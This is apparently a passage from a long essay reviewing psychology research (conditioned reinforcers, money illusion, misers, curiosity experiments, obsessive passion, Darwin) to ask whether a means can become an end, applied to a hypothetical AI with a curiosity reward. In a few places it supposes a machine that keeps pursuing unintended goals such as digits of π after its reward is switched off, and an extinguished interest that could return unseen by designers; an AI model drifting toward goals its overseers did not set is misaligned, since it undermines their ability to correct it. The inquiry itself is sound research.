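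Rigoli thinks animals evolved to treat some means as ends because it saves effort. Planning a hunt, like planning a game of chess, involves far more possible sequences of moves than a brain can examine. If something leads to innate rewards in most situations, an animal can do well by seeking that thing without working out each time what it will lead to. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that the animal will keep seeking the thing when it has stopped being useful, because the animal no longer checks.

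The experiments used lights and sounds, so it is less clear whether the process applies to anything as abstract as inquiry. Rigoli suggests that someone whose community approves when they attend services, wear traditional clothes and obey their parents might come to value each of these, infer that they value "respecting tradition", and then pursue it in new situations. A student who liked enough separate puzzles might similarly come to value mathematics. Rigoli calls this explanation speculative, and no experiment has tested it.

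### How long the value lasts

A cue can become an end without remaining one permanently. Rigoli reports that conditioned reinforcers, too, are subject to extinction. This is compatible with the devaluation experiments. Parkinson's rats had learned that the sugar was bad, but before the test they had never encountered the cue without sugar. Burke's rats began to encounter it without sugar during the test, and their preference held up for three half-hour sessions, which is too short a time to show that it would last for life.

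Switching off a curiosity reward would combine the two procedures. Surprise would lose its value at once, as the sugar did, and later discoveries would go unrewarded. The rat experiments suggest that the machine would still be attracted to its favourite subjects at first, and that the attraction would fade as it kept studying them, if it was still updating its values. McClelland's description of functional autonomy as slow extinction fits conditioned reinforcers well.

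A learned response can come back after it has faded. An animal that has stopped responding to a cue in one chamber often starts again when it meets the cue in another, and sometimes in the same chamber after time has passed. This suggests that extinction teaches the animal that the reward doesn't come here and now, but leaves the older learning intact. These findings come from ordinary conditioned responses such as salivation. Rigoli says it is an open question whether the value of a conditioned reinforcer also returns, and that even its extinction still needs systematic study. If the value does return, designers who watched a machine lose interest in π during testing could not be sure that the interest would stay gone.

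Rigoli finds a further hint of durability in human ethical values, which people mostly acquire by the end of adolescence and largely keep as adults. But these adults usually also keep the friends, family and self-respect that reward them for holding their values, so this is poor evidence that the values would last without those rewards.

Some learning researchers have doubted that cues acquire value, but Parkinson's result is hard to explain with two versions of this older view. In one version, the cue only signals where or when food is available. In another, it bridges a delay by helping an animal connect what it just did with food that comes later. Both ideas probably explain a good deal of everyday animal training, where the food does eventually arrive. In Parkinson's test, though, there was no food for the cue to connect with the lever press, and rats would have little reason to work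 for a signal of food that makes them sick. A defender could reply that the rats hadn't fully carried over their dislike of the sugar to the test, but in Burke's follow-up, devaluation did change what rats would work for.

A cue should hold its value longer after the food stops if food followed it only some of the time during training. A rat that has always had food after a light will notice immediately when the food stops, whereas a rat used to long unrewarded runs has little reason to think anything has changed. Inquiry is more like the second case, since most experiments and attempted proofs lead nowhere. A machine whose curiosity reward came rarely and unpredictably might therefore take longer to give up.

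Another possibility is to pair the cue with several rewards. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner proposed in 1953 that this makes a cue especially valuable, and gave money, praise and high grades as examples. Rigoli judges that experiments have given the idea "at best modest support". He has proposed instead that a cue becomes more valuable when it predicts a reward in many different settings, but that too lacks a systematic test.

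Even if Skinner was right, a cue of this kind would be a poor test of whether a means has become an end, because losing one reward leaves the others in place, as with Allport's sailor. The same would be true of the solar-cell machine if it used information for a hundred projects and its owners cancelled one.

### Cues that get in the way

In some experiments the cue becomes so attractive that the animal loses the reward it stands for. Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, recount how Breland and Breland trained animals to drop an object into a chute in exchange for food. The animals learned to do it, but later became unable to part with the object, much like a miser with money, and this interfered with getting the food. This sort of problem tends to develop gradually, as the useless action replaces the useful one.

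If a key lights up shortly before food arrives, pigeons start pecking the key, even though the food comes whether they peck or not. In 1969 Williams and Williams changed the rule so that pecking the lit key cancelled the food on that trial. The birds pecked less than before but kept pecking, so they lost food they would otherwise have received.

Dayan and colleagues explain this as a competition between a learned preference and an innate tendency. What the bird has learned about the results of its actions favours holding back, but a lit key that predicts food triggers an innate tendency to approach and peck, which grows stronger the more food the bird expects. In their model, the innate tendency has a weight ω, between 0 and 1, and the learned preference has a weight of 1 − ω. The simulated pigeon learns to hold back on almost every trial when ω is 0.2, but on only about 40 per cent of trials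 when ω is 0.8.

In these cases, a cue that once helped the animal get food controls its behaviour so strongly that the animal loses food by responding to it. This doesn't prove that a learned value outlasts its reward. The pigeons still got food whenever they managed not to peck, so the lit key went on predicting food. In the model, the pull of the key is proportional to the food the bird expects, so the pull would disappear if the food stopped altogether. The pigeon may not even want the key, in the sense of making plans to get it; it may simply be unable to stop pecking at something that predicts food.

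A cue can also make an animal pursue a reward it doesn't currently need. According to the review *A neural systems analysis of the potentiation of feeding by conditioned stimuli*, rats that are already full eat more when they encounter a cue that was paired with food while they were hungry. The food is still available and presumably still tastes good, so this is another case in which part of the original reward remains.

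Animals with the same training differ a great deal in how they treat a cue. When a cue appears in one place and food arrives in another, some individuals approach the cue (*sign-tracking*) and others go to where the food will be (*goal-tracking*). *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (2015) found that making the food worthless reduced goal-tracking but not sign-tracking. So the same history of rewards may leave one animal with a new attraction to the cue that no longer depends on the food, and another with information about where to find the food. An average over a group of rats would hide this difference. If people differ in the same way, that might partly explain why one student comes to love chemistry and another only passes the exam.

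### Goals that people pick up without a reward

People can start working for something arbitrary even if it hasn't been paired with food or comfort. In a 2008 experiment by Greer and Singer-Dudek, which Rigoli considers among the best evidence for this, children aged three to five received a small plastic disc for each correct answer. The discs did not affect their performance. The children then watched other children receive the same discs, but could not see what the others had done to get them. After that, the discs improved their performance on another task.

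Rigoli argues that the children inferred that their peers wanted the discs and adopted that goal themselves, a process he calls imitative incentive learning. Since the discs had never come with any other reward, he concludes that the children wanted them for their own sake. That conclusion seems premature, because a child who sees others collecting discs may suppose they are useful, or may not want to be left out, and wanting to belong is probably innate. Ruling out these explanations would require letting the children discover that the discs could not be exchanged for anything and did not impress anyone, then seeing whether they still worked to get them.

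Adults also set themselves arbitrary goals. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, note that people work hard to solve a puzzle or climb a mountain when the only apparent reward is having done it. They propose that the brain treats a new goal as it treats a bodily need. An animal has a *setpoint* for hydration, a level that its body tries to maintain, and water is rewarding to the extent that it brings the animal closer to that level. When someone decides to finish a crossword, the finished crossword becomes a setpoint, and each solved clue is rewarding because it brings them closer to finishing.

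If this theory is right, a goal can produce reward as soon as someone adopts it, without first being paired with another reward. That would explain why Ovsiankina's subjects wanted to return to their interrupted tasks. This reward would also have two limits that a conditioned reinforcer lacks. It stops when the person reaches the setpoint, and because people have many setpoints at once, the theory predicts that they will turn to whichever need they have neglected most. The first limit doesn't apply to a goal with no end point, such as calculating more digits of π, but the second still does unless the agent has no other needs.

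Juechems and Summerfield's theory is difficult to test on volunteers in a laboratory. Rigoli gives the example of a Stroop task, in which participants read words and ignore the colour of the ink. A participant clearly has a goal, but may care about it only as a way to feel capable, avoid boredom or please the experimenter. Rigoli notes that research has yet to show that telling people to pursue a neutral thing can make them value it for itself.

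## Money as a means and as an end

Most people would still give Mill's miser as their example of a means turning into an end. Money is also a good case for testing the idea, because experimenters can quickly invent a new kind and governments sometimes make an old kind worthless. Lea and Webley (2006), in *Money as tool, money as drug*, point out that money has existed for only about 3,000 years, too short a time for people to have evolved an instinct for it. They offer two theories of why people want it so strongly anyway.

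According to Tool Theory, people want money only because, and only as far as, they can exchange it for goods and services. This includes spending it to impress the neighbours, which is another way of using money as a tool. According to Drug Theory, money also attracts people beyond its usefulness, because it triggers some motive that evolved for another purpose. Saccharin triggers the taste for sugar in this way, and a striped knitting needle makes herring gull chicks beg from it for food. Lea and Webley think money works similarly but through thought, as erotic writing does. They suggest that it triggers both a childhood liking for playing with small objects and an urge to trade, which grew out of exchanging favours with people outside the family.

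Drug Theory supports premise 2 only in versions where money acquires value through learning and keeps it after the original reward stops. Allport's functional autonomy, which Lea and Webley count as a version of Drug Theory, fits this description. In their own version, coins attract people by exciting an inborn urge to trade, much as saccharin attracts people by tasting sweet. Someone who likes saccharin would presumably lose interest in it if sweetness stopped being pleasant. Likewise, people drawn to coins would still be rewarded by the urge to trade, so the value of money would not have outlasted its source. Coins would then be like the digits of π in Byrnes's story, which the machine pursues while its curiosity reward is still running. A finding that Tool Theory can't explain may therefore still give premise 2 no support.

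### Where money and its uses come apart

Some of Lea and Webley's evidence shows only that people treat money as special. Children overestimate the size of coins compared with similar objects. Young adults in Britain feel that it is wrong to give their mothers cash, but a less useful book token is often much more acceptable. Lea and Webley argue that people would never refuse a mere tool in this way. In a commentary published with the article, Markman and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that paying a neighbour for help with a flat tyre is insulting because everyone recognises money as the tool of the market, so the payment turns a favour into a purchase. That seems right, and reluctance to give money as a gift is also odd evidence that people love money.

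Money illusion, the tendency to respond to the face amount of money and not to what it will buy, is more relevant. An example is being pleased with a 5 per cent rise in a year when prices also rise by 5 per cent. Weber, Rangel and colleagues (2009), in *The medial prefrontal cortex exhibits money illusion*, scanned people's brains while they received prizes. In one of two conditions, the face amounts and the prices were both higher, so the prizes had the same real worth. According to a news account quoted in Angry Bear's *Money Illusion and Link Theft* (2009), the participants knew both price catalogues, and the experimenters had told them that their buying power would not change. Even so, part of the prefrontal cortex that responds to rewards was more active when the amounts were larger. The size of this effect correlated with how much money illusion people showed when they evaluated transactions.

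*A Nickel Ain't Worth a Dime Anymore*, a later brain study, notes that rational theories can explain much of the behavioural evidence for money illusion. They have more trouble explaining the brain scans. A natural explanation is that larger sums have bought more goods throughout people's lives, so the number itself has become a conditioned reinforcer. But the money bought something in both conditions, so the scans can't show whether the response would persist if the money bought nothing.

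Lea and Webley also cite a brain study in which the offer of immediate money activated areas associated with immediate reward, although the money came as tokens for an online bookshop and the books would take days to arrive. They say this is the opposite of what one would expect from Tool Theory. They overstate the conflict, because a signal of a coming reward can have this effect. Kemp and Grace, in another commentary, cite research in which single dopamine neurons fired at a cue for a reward much as they did at the reward itself.

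### Points, air miles and a raffle

Hsee and colleagues (2003), in *Medium Maximization*, tested tokens that people had no history with. They call such a token a *medium*, meaning something people receive as the immediate reward for effort that is worth nothing in itself but can be traded for something they want. One group of students could work for six minutes and get a gallon of vanilla ice cream, or for seven minutes and get a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose the shorter task and the vanilla, according to the summary in AcaWiki's *Medium maximization*. For another group, the six-minute task paid 60 points and the seven-minute task paid 100. Students could trade 50 to 99 points for vanilla, or 100 for pistachio. The work and the ice cream were the same, but more than half of this group chose the longer task and got pistachio, the generally less popular flavour.

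So the points changed what people chose, and some of them probably got ice cream they liked less. Hsee and colleagues attribute this to an illusion of advantage, in which 100 points look much better than 60. They found that a medium can also make an uncertain outcome look certain, or make the returns on extra effort look constant when they are shrinking.

This result doesn't show that the students wanted points for themselves. They learned about the points a few minutes before choosing, and then traded them for ice cream. More points usually mean a better prize, so a student in a hurry could have followed that rule and chosen wrongly in this case. To find out whether the points had become an end, researchers would have to remove the ice cream and see whether any students still preferred 100 points to 60.

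People have more time to become attached to air miles. Kemp and Grace reasoned that miles look like money but buy much less, so if money is partly a drug, people should overvalue miles even more than cash. In a British study, people would pay about £23 for 100 air miles that were apparently worth £7 to £12. In New Zealand, the median offer for 1,000 frequent-flyer points was NZ$50, but the points were worth NZ$12.50 based on cheap tickets. Members of frequent-flyer schemes offered more than non-members.

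Kemp and Grace take this as support for Drug Theory, but people may simply misjudge what a point is worth. Members might also offer more because they fly more and can use the points. Spiller and Ariely (2018) observe that research on the form and number of tokens rests on the assumption that a medium's value "remains grounded in its potential uses". Whether a scheme gives 1 point per dollar or 100 may matter, but how much a point can buy also matters.

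Game scores are a stronger example than money because they need not buy anything. Tu and Hsee (2018) report in *Hedonomics* that players are happier and more eager to continue when their score rises faster and faster (10, 20, 40, 80) than when it rises evenly, even if the score is spurious and earns them nothing. These players are pursuing a number with no use, but probably because they enjoy the feeling of progress, which no one has to learn to like.

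Markman and colleagues describe an experiment that separates the two readings of money better than most experiments do. They approached German students who smoked, just after a long lecture during which they couldn't. Half drank coffee in the classroom, which made them want a cigarette more. The other half drank theirs outside and smoked. All could then buy 25-pfennig raffle tickets. The prize was three cartons of cigarettes for some students and about the same value in cash for others. The draw was a week away, so neither prize could satisfy their current craving.

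Craving a cigarette made students slightly more likely to buy tickets to win cigarettes. Students who had just smoked bought tickets to win cash fairly readily, but those craving a cigarette rarely did. If they had valued cash for what it could buy, the craving shouldn't have made it less appealing, since cash buys cigarettes. They treated money as a separate good, unrelated to smoking. This is evidence that people don't always work out money's value from its uses when they make a choice. It also suggests that the value they give it instead is rather fragile, since a craving for a cigarette could override it.

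### When money stops buying things

Lea and Webley acknowledge that when a currency collapses, people lose interest in it very quickly. Romanowich and colleagues illustrate their commentary with a photograph of a woman in Germany in 1923 using a pile of marks as kindling. They accept that tokens can keep motivating people after losing their value, but say the effect is typically fleeting, which is what extinction would produce.

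In their original article, Lea and Webley point out that people rarely lose all interest in a collapsed currency, since some keep a few old notes. They add that a collapse doesn't put people off money in general, since Latin Americans who had given up on their local currencies were still eager for dollars. The evidence about old notes is anecdotal, and people keep train tickets too. The demand for dollars doesn't support Drug Theory, because dollars could still buy things.

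Currency collapse is therefore evidence against the view that ordinary people value banknotes for their own sake. It is weaker evidence against premise 2, because a collapse stops money from buying goods, whereas a devaluation test keeps the link between them and makes the goods worthless. The equivalent for money would be someone who could still buy anything in the shops but no longer wanted any of it. People who have far more money than they can use are therefore more informative cases.

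### What would show that a miser loves money

The sociologist Georg Simmel wrote that for the miser all other goods lie at the edge of existence, and from each of them "a straight road leads to the centre, to money". If this describes many people, money is a strong case of a means becoming an end. Ross and Spurrett (2006), in *Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors*, argue that hoarding money for its own sake, rather than for status or security, is extremely rare. They give no figures, but they are right that Lea and Webley give none either.

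Most people who look like misers could have ordinary reasons for keeping their money. An old woman with a large bank balance doesn't know how long she will live or what her care will cost, so she can't say how much is enough. Siegfried Dewitte suggests in his commentary that money protects people from depending on others, who might exploit them. Someone with that motive would keep wanting money even in times of plenty. David Booth thinks misers may have inherited a drive to hoard. Many animals store far more food than they need, and laboratory rats will even hoard blocks of wood. If he is right, misers hoard money to satisfy a drive they already had.

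Kemp and Grace offer fear as another explanation. Dogs that have learned to jump a hurdle to avoid an electric shock keep jumping long after the experimenter has disconnected the shock, much as a crash victim who never drives again stays afraid. They apply this to workaholics, who live in fear of poverty even though they may never have been poor. It fits misers at least as well. A man who went hungry as a boy and never lets his savings fall will not discover that he could manage on half of them. In Rigoli's terms, the error would be in his beliefs about what leads to what, and money would still be a means to safety from a danger that has passed.

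Two tests could help distinguish these motives. The first is to guarantee the miser an income for life that covers rent, food and any nursing he might need. If he was only being careful, he should start to spend, though perhaps slowly, because if he is frightened he will need time to trust the guarantee. The second is to offer him extra money on condition that nobody ever learns of it, which should put him off if he wants to be admired. Neither test would be enough alone, since he might be both frightened and vain.

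A more decisive case, though one rarely found in stories about misers, would be a miser who knows he has a few weeks to live, has no heirs or favourite charities, and still refuses to pay for a softer bed. Saving can no longer bring him security, and if he keeps the hoard secret, it can't bring him status. He might still be refusing out of habit, so one would also have to offer him an unfamiliar way of adding to the hoard that made him slightly less comfortable, much as Burke and colleagues gave their rats a new lever. If he made the effort to learn it, it would be hard to deny that he wanted the money for itself, although Booth could still attribute his behaviour to the hoarding drive.

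### Earning too much

In 2013, Hsee and colleagues studied *overearning*, their term for failing to stop earning when one has enough. Students could earn Dove chocolates by listening to unpleasant white noise, and they put up with it to earn more than they could eat. The researchers concluded that people overearn because of "mindless accumulation", even when it makes them less happy.

The consultancy Aubrey Daniels, in *Overearning: another reason not to believe everything you read in the newspapers*, objects that the experiment was too narrow to support such a general claim. Earning chocolates is certainly very different from a career in banking. But even if the result generalises, it is evidence against the idea that earning had become an end. "Mindless" accumulation means that people carry on earning because they haven't asked themselves how much they need. Someone who valued earning for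 itself could realise they had plenty and still carry on.

A rule such as "earn while you can" also serves most people well, because most people are never sure that they have enough. It would lead them astray only in unusual conditions, such as a laboratory experiment in which their appetite is limited, or a very successful business. The solar-cell machine could also overshoot, gathering far more information than its project required without valuing information at all. That might be wasteful, but its owners could correct it by having the machine check what it needed.

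### Working without needing the wage

Most people work because they need the money, and a large lottery prize removes that need. A winner who quits right away was evidently working for the money. If she keeps her job, she seems to have turned a means into an end, but that end would be the work rather than the money, since her wages now make little difference to what she can buy.

Her job may also still give her other rewards. Moller and Deci (2014), in *The Psychology of Getting Paid*, argue that people have a basic need to feel competent, and that payment can help to meet it, as when a struggling author receives a first advance from a respected publisher. Most jobs also provide company and a reason to get up. The winner is therefore like Allport's sailor, who lost one reward and kept the rest. Her case would be better evidence if she kept working alone, unpaid and without anyone knowing.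 It is also not obvious that years of wages would make someone love a job, since payment can weaken people's interest in what they are paid for.

People who are already rich and keep trying to earn more are a closer match for the miser. Some of them don't feel rich. Moller and Deci describe the "golden handcuffs" of employees who are used to a high salary and feel they can't afford to leave. Others care about rank. Kevin Kniffin's commentary gives the example of professional athletes who already earn millions and complain that they are underpaid, because a salary shows who matters most. He also cites the economist Robert Frank, who found that in firms where people work closely together, the best performers accept less pay than their output would justify in exchange for higher standing among their colleagues. People who will give up money for status don't seem to have money as their highest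 end.

Ainslie thinks money can still excite people who don't need it because they need rare and difficult prizes to keep their emotions from going stale. Money makes an excellent prize, in his view, because it is so useful that everybody competes for it. Some of his acquaintances admitted to being tempted to drive so far for cheaper petrol that the trip would cost more than it saved, just for the sensation of winning. An income stops being exciting once it becomes predictable, although it buys as much as before. If money itself had become the end, a predictable income should be as welcome as a surprising one. On Ainslie's account, too, the excitement depends on money's usefulness, and a currency that loses its use will, after a while, lose its value as a prize.

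*Money: Motivation, metaphors, and mores* (Lea and Webley, 2006), a reply to commentators, still holds that money is both a tool and a drug. It is probably right that pure Tool Theory is false. People misjudge what money is worth to them, respond to its face value, and sometimes forget what it is for. But this doesn't show that they would still value money if it lost every reward behind it. True misers and the very rich might, but they nearly always have security, rank or the pleasure of winning to motivate them. Money is therefore weaker evidence for premise 2 than its fame suggests, and weaker than the rats that worked for a cue after the food paired with it had made them sick. It does support a milder kind of drift, in which a learner overvalues something useful, perhaps by several times, but drops it when it plainly stops being useful.

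## Curiosity and obsessive passion in scientists

The desire to know things may well be innate, unlike the desire for money. The best evidence comes from experiments in which people and animals give up rewards for *non-instrumental* information, which they can't use to get anything else.

### Paying for useless information

Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, had 40 people play a long series of lotteries, each with an even chance of winning 20 cents or nothing. While they waited for each result, they watched five cards turn over one at a time. They could choose cards whose colours revealed the result, which cost up to 5 cents of any winnings, or cards whose colours meant nothing. They knew their choice couldn't affect the lottery, and they would learn the result within seconds anyway. They still gave up 2.87 per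 cent of their possible winnings to find out early, and a second group of 40 gave up 2.75 per cent.

Other studies have found larger sacrifices for early information. *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* (Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports that 565 people gave up an average of 1 cent a trial, or 17 per cent of what they could expect to win, to see their prize straight away. One of the four monkeys in the study gave up 16 per cent of its juice. In an earlier gambling task, according to the University of Rochester, monkeys chose to learn the result early even when this meant up to 25 per cent less water.

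People in the human experiment were also paying for something other than information, though. They paid 1.06 cents when the prize was uncertain and 0.72 cents when it was certain and there was nothing to find out. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to see confirmation that the money was coming. If so, curiosity accounts for only about a third of the 1.06 cents.

Giving up a few cents is a small sacrifice, so Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023) used pain instead in *When knowledge hurts*. Forty volunteers could learn how much they had won on a coin flip only if they accepted a burst of heat on the forearm. They kept their winnings either way. They accepted even the most painful of three heat levels, which averaged 45.8°C, in nearly half of the trials.

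*Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger* (Lau, Ozono and colleagues, 2020) came closer to scientific curiosity, because its volunteers wanted an explanation. They watched short videos of magic tricks and rated how curious they were about each solution. A wheel of fortune then showed them the odds of a gamble. If they gambled and won, they might get to see how the trick worked, but if they lost, they could expect an electric shock at the end of the session. On other trials the prize was food, and the volunteers had not eaten for at least two hours.

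In the first experiment, with 32 people, the more curious someone was about a trick, the more likely they were to gamble on it. Curiosity raised the chance of gambling about as much as appetite did. In the second, 29 people also estimated their odds before deciding. Curiosity had no detectable effect on the estimates, so they apparently weren't playing down the risk. Another 61 people did the task in a brain scanner, half of them with trivia questions instead of tricks, and curiosity again made them gamble more. The team never delivered the shocks, although most of the people they asked had expected them, and had set the shock to be uncomfortable but not painful. The experiments therefore show that people will risk some discomfort to satisfy idle curiosity, but not that they will ruin their health for it.

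Brain scans showed more activity in the striatum, a region involved in reward, when people accepted a gamble than when they refused one, whether the prize was food or an answer. *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking* (2026) reports a similar difference in one part of the striatum when people chose to find out what might have happened. Lau and colleagues warn that the striatum does more than process reward, so people's choices are better evidence than the scans.

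A sceptic can explain the lottery results without an innate reward for information. Early news sometimes includes a card that means "you've won". That card has repeatedly come before money, so it could have become a conditioned reinforcer, like the light that comes before a rat's food. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) considers this explanation for a range of animals. Pigeons and starlings prefer an option with early signals even when the alternative is five times more profitable, but pigeons don't seem to want signals that announce only bad outcomes. Conditioned reinforcement may fully explain the pigeons' preference. It is less convincing for rats, which prefer the informative option even when no distinct signal announces a win.

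Conditioned reinforcement also doesn't easily explain an interest in magic tricks, or in a game with no prize. Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, gave Japanese macaques a touchscreen game similar to hide-and-seek. Pressing either of two buttons made a puppet appear, and the buttons differed in how unpredictable its position was. The monkeys shifted towards the moderately unpredictable button. They never received food for playing, so an innate liking for moderate uncertainty is the simplest explanation.

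These experiments make it hard to share Allport's doubt that curiosity is innate, and his argument about Pasteur depended on that doubt. People probably have something like the curiosity reward that Byrnes expects in a brain-like AGI.

### How a surprise becomes a specialism

Curiosity about a magic trick ends when the magician explains it, whereas a scientist may stay curious about one subject for fifty years. *The Four-Phase Model of Interest Development* (Hidi and Renninger, 2006) describes how short-lived curiosity might grow into lasting interest.

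Allport's student chose his course because it met at a convenient hour. If the course was chemistry, his interest might develop in four phases. In the first week, a clear liquid suddenly turns blue and catches his attention. This is *triggered situational interest*, and it may fade within hours. If he has a good teacher and enjoyable practical work, his attention may last through the term, which is *maintained situational interest*. In the phase of *emerging individual interest*, he starts to ask his own questions and to read about chemistry without being told to. With a *well-developed individual interest*, he returns to chemistry year after year without prompting, and keeps going when the work is frustrating.

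The model was built for teachers, and it describes the phases better than it explains why one student passes through all of them and another stops at the blue liquid. But Hidi and Renninger also observed that knowledge and value develop along with interest, according to *Exploring interest in education*, an OISE article about Hidi's research. This helps explain the mechanism, because knowledge affects how much curiosity reward a subject can give. A beginner who opens a chemistry journal understands almost nothing and so finds nothing surprising, while an expert may find several surprises in one issue. After ten years of study, a chemist can probably satisfy his curiosity more easily in chemistry than anywhere else, because in another field, such as botany, he would have to start again.

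A person could therefore become attached to one subject for life without valuing it as an end. The chemist might stay in chemistry only because it keeps leading to discoveries. Allport pointed out that his student was unhappy without the subject, but someone who loses the only field he knows well also loses most of his chances to discover things.

Hidi and Renninger chose the word "phase" over "stage" partly because an interest can fade at any point, even in the last phase, if nothing sustains it. In a 2026 update to *The Four-Phase Model Of Interest Development*, they tell teachers that interest is malleable and that fluctuations are normal. This is some evidence against premise 2, that a learned value can outlast the reward that created it, because even a well-developed interest seems to need continued support.

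### Harmonious and obsessive passion

Some people keep doing an activity after it stops making them happy. *Les Passions de l'Âme* (Vallerand, Blanchard and colleagues, 2003) defines a passion as a strong inclination towards an activity that people like, find important, and put time and energy into. They think a passion becomes part of a person's identity, so someone who loves the guitar comes to see themselves as a guitar player. In their *dualistic model*, this can happen in two ways.

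With *harmonious passion*, people take up the activity freely, nothing else depends on it, and they can leave it alone when they have other things to do. With *obsessive passion*, they feel compelled to do it. This can happen because their self-esteem or other people's acceptance has come to depend on the activity, or because their excitement about it has got out of control. A harmoniously passionate biologist might forget about her cells on a family holiday, while an obsessively passionate one would spend the holiday thinking about them and might feel worthless if she had no results to show when she got back.

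The team measured both kinds of passion with a questionnaire, the Passion Scale. They asked 539 college students to name an activity that was very dear to them and to rate statements about it from 1 to 7. The statements for harmonious passion described being in control of the activity and fitting it in with the rest of life, while those for obsessive passion described compulsion and conflict. Separate questions covered mood, concentration, and how the students felt when something kept them from the activity.

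The model predicts that harmonious passion goes with good mood and absorption and causes little conflict. Obsessive passion should bring guilt afterwards, frustration when the person can't do the activity, and trouble with work and family. Lalande (2017) adds that obsessive passion leads people to neglect other important activities, and cites earlier work linking it to conflict with partners. The model also predicts that harmoniously passionate people persist while the activity does them good and may give it up if it regularly harms them, whereas obsessively passionate people persist even when they don't enjoy it and it damages their relationships. Vallerand and colleagues ran four studies with more than 900 participants and report that the results supported the model. Two of the studies examined this rigid persistence.

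These questionnaires record what people say about themselves, and they can't establish whether obsessive passion or unhappiness came first. Unhappy people may throw themselves into an activity to escape the rest of their lives. Obsessive passion is also linked to conflict partly because some of the statements used to measure it are about conflict. The students' favourite activities were mostly ones like dance, hockey and skiing, which they did for about eight hours a week, but scientists do science for a living, so it is likely to get in the way of other things sometimes.

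By Vallerand's account, harmonious passion may well end when the activity stops being good for the person, even though it looks like the purest case of loving something for its own sake. Obsessive passion continues after the enjoyment has gone, which makes it the better candidate for premise 2. But the theory explains this by saying that the person's self-esteem or acceptance is at stake. The biologist who no longer enjoys her cells could still lose one of these by leaving them, so her passion has outlived one reward because another sustains it, as with Allport's sailor. Only the second route to obsessive passion, through excitement that has got out of control, might produce a passion with no other reward behind it, and the questionnaire doesn't separate the two routes.

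### Darwin's barnacles

Charles Darwin described his devotion to science frankly in the autobiography he wrote for his family in 1876. He had loved poetry until he was thirty or so, and as a schoolboy he had taken intense delight in Shakespeare. In his sixties he tried Shakespeare again and found it "so intolerably dull that it nauseated me". He had also almost lost his taste for pictures and music. He wrote that his mind seemed to have become a "machine for grinding general laws out of large collections of facts".

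This is partly a story about an interest that took over a man's life, although Darwin still enjoyed novels, travel books and histories. But his love of poetry is evidence on the other side, because it did not become functionally autonomous. Reading Shakespeare had once been as much an end for him as anything could be. When the plays stopped giving him pleasure, he stopped reading them, and was sorry about it.

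Darwin's science didn't begin as a means, either. For practical reasons, his father sent him to Edinburgh to study medicine, which he disliked and gave up, and then to Cambridge to prepare for the Church, but his keenest interest there was collecting beetles. He had enough family money that he never needed a salary. He never came to pursue medicine or the Church for its own sake, as he did natural history, which he had enjoyed from the start.

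The best test in Darwin's life is his work on barnacles, which took him about eight years, from 1846 to 1854. Allport's student left open whether a person would stay with a subject that had become boring. In 1852 Darwin wrote to his cousin William Darwin Fox, "I hate a Barnacle as no man ever did before," but he carried on for another two years. He believed that nobody had much right to theorise about species without having described many of them in detail, and he had an unpublished theory about species. The barnacles had therefore become a means to the larger project, as well as a job he wanted to finish. Afterwards he went back to the species question, and he later wondered whether the barnacles had been worth so much time.

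Darwin's interest in science as a whole did last, but approval and relief from discomfort helped sustain it, along with whatever he got from finding things out. He says that the ambition "to be esteemed by my fellow naturalists" greatly helped his love of natural science, and that the excitement of the work made him forget, for a while, the illness that troubled him for most of his adult life.

### The reward that is never switched off

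Other scientists have been as devoted as Darwin was. In the early 1950s the psychologist Anne Roe studied 64 eminent American scientists and found that the trait they all shared was absorption in their work. They had worked long hours for years, often with few holidays, because they preferred working to anything else. There are at least four explanations for this, and the evidence from her study isn't enough to choose between them.

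One is selection, because Roe picked people who had already succeeded, and most people whose interest in physics fades at twenty-five never become eminent physicists. Even if interests fade at random, a sample of those who stayed will include nobody whose interest has faded. Any survey of working researchers has this problem, including one that uses the Passion Scale. Following a whole class of doctoral students for thirty years, including those who left, would show much better how long such interests last. If Woodworth is right about inborn gifts, the selection is stronger still, since those who stayed may be the ones born ready to love the subject.

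Status could also explain why eminent scientists keep working, since they have prizes, students and colleagues who care what they think. But some scientists keep working after everyone has stopped paying attention, such as a retired chemist with a bench in his garage, which makes it hard to believe that status explains everything.

The main difficulty with using scientists as evidence is that the retired chemist may still be curious. His salary stopped when he retired and his reputation may have faded, but each experiment that surprises him still triggers the same kind of curiosity reward that first drew him to chemistry. His devotion alone doesn't show whether he has come to value chemistry for itself (functional autonomy) or is still being rewarded for it, because both explanations predict the same behaviour for as long as the reward lasts.

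A scientist who neglects his health and his children for his research may have a very strong curiosity reward, or he may have weak competing rewards, so even devotion this extreme doesn't show how strong his curiosity reward is.

Testing this would require finding a scientist who had lost all capacity to enjoy finding things out, and seeing whether he kept working when nobody would know. Severe depression can remove that enjoyment, but it also removes energy and other pleasures, so we learn little if a depressed scientist gives up his research. A drug might remove the enjoyment more selectively. Lau and colleagues recommend drug studies to find out how curiosity works in the brain, but their own results suggest that removing curiosity alone would be difficult. The striatum responded in much the same way to food and to answers, so a drug that dulled one response would probably dull the other.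 It might also weaken the learned value that the experiment was supposed to measure.

Programmers could turn off a curiosity reward in a machine and leave everything else running. This never happens to a scientist, so biographies of scientists can't show what the machine would do next.

### When payment weakens an interest

Psychologists have also studied the reverse of the miser's change, in which people come to treat an end as a means. The standard method is to pay people for something they already do for fun, stop paying, and see whether they still do it.

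Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico's *Beyond Reinforcement* describes Edward Deci's first experiment, from 1971, in which 24 people worked on an enjoyable three-dimensional puzzle in three sessions. In the second session, Deci paid half of them a dollar for each puzzle they solved. In the first and third sessions, he left everyone alone for eight minutes with the puzzles and some magazines, and secretly timed how long they spent on the puzzles. From the first session to the third, that time fell more among the people he had paid. The difference was only marginally significant, and Ryan and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Deci's theory, say the study was too small by modern standards. In another experiment, Deci praised people instead of paying them, and their interest held up while that of the unpraised group declined.

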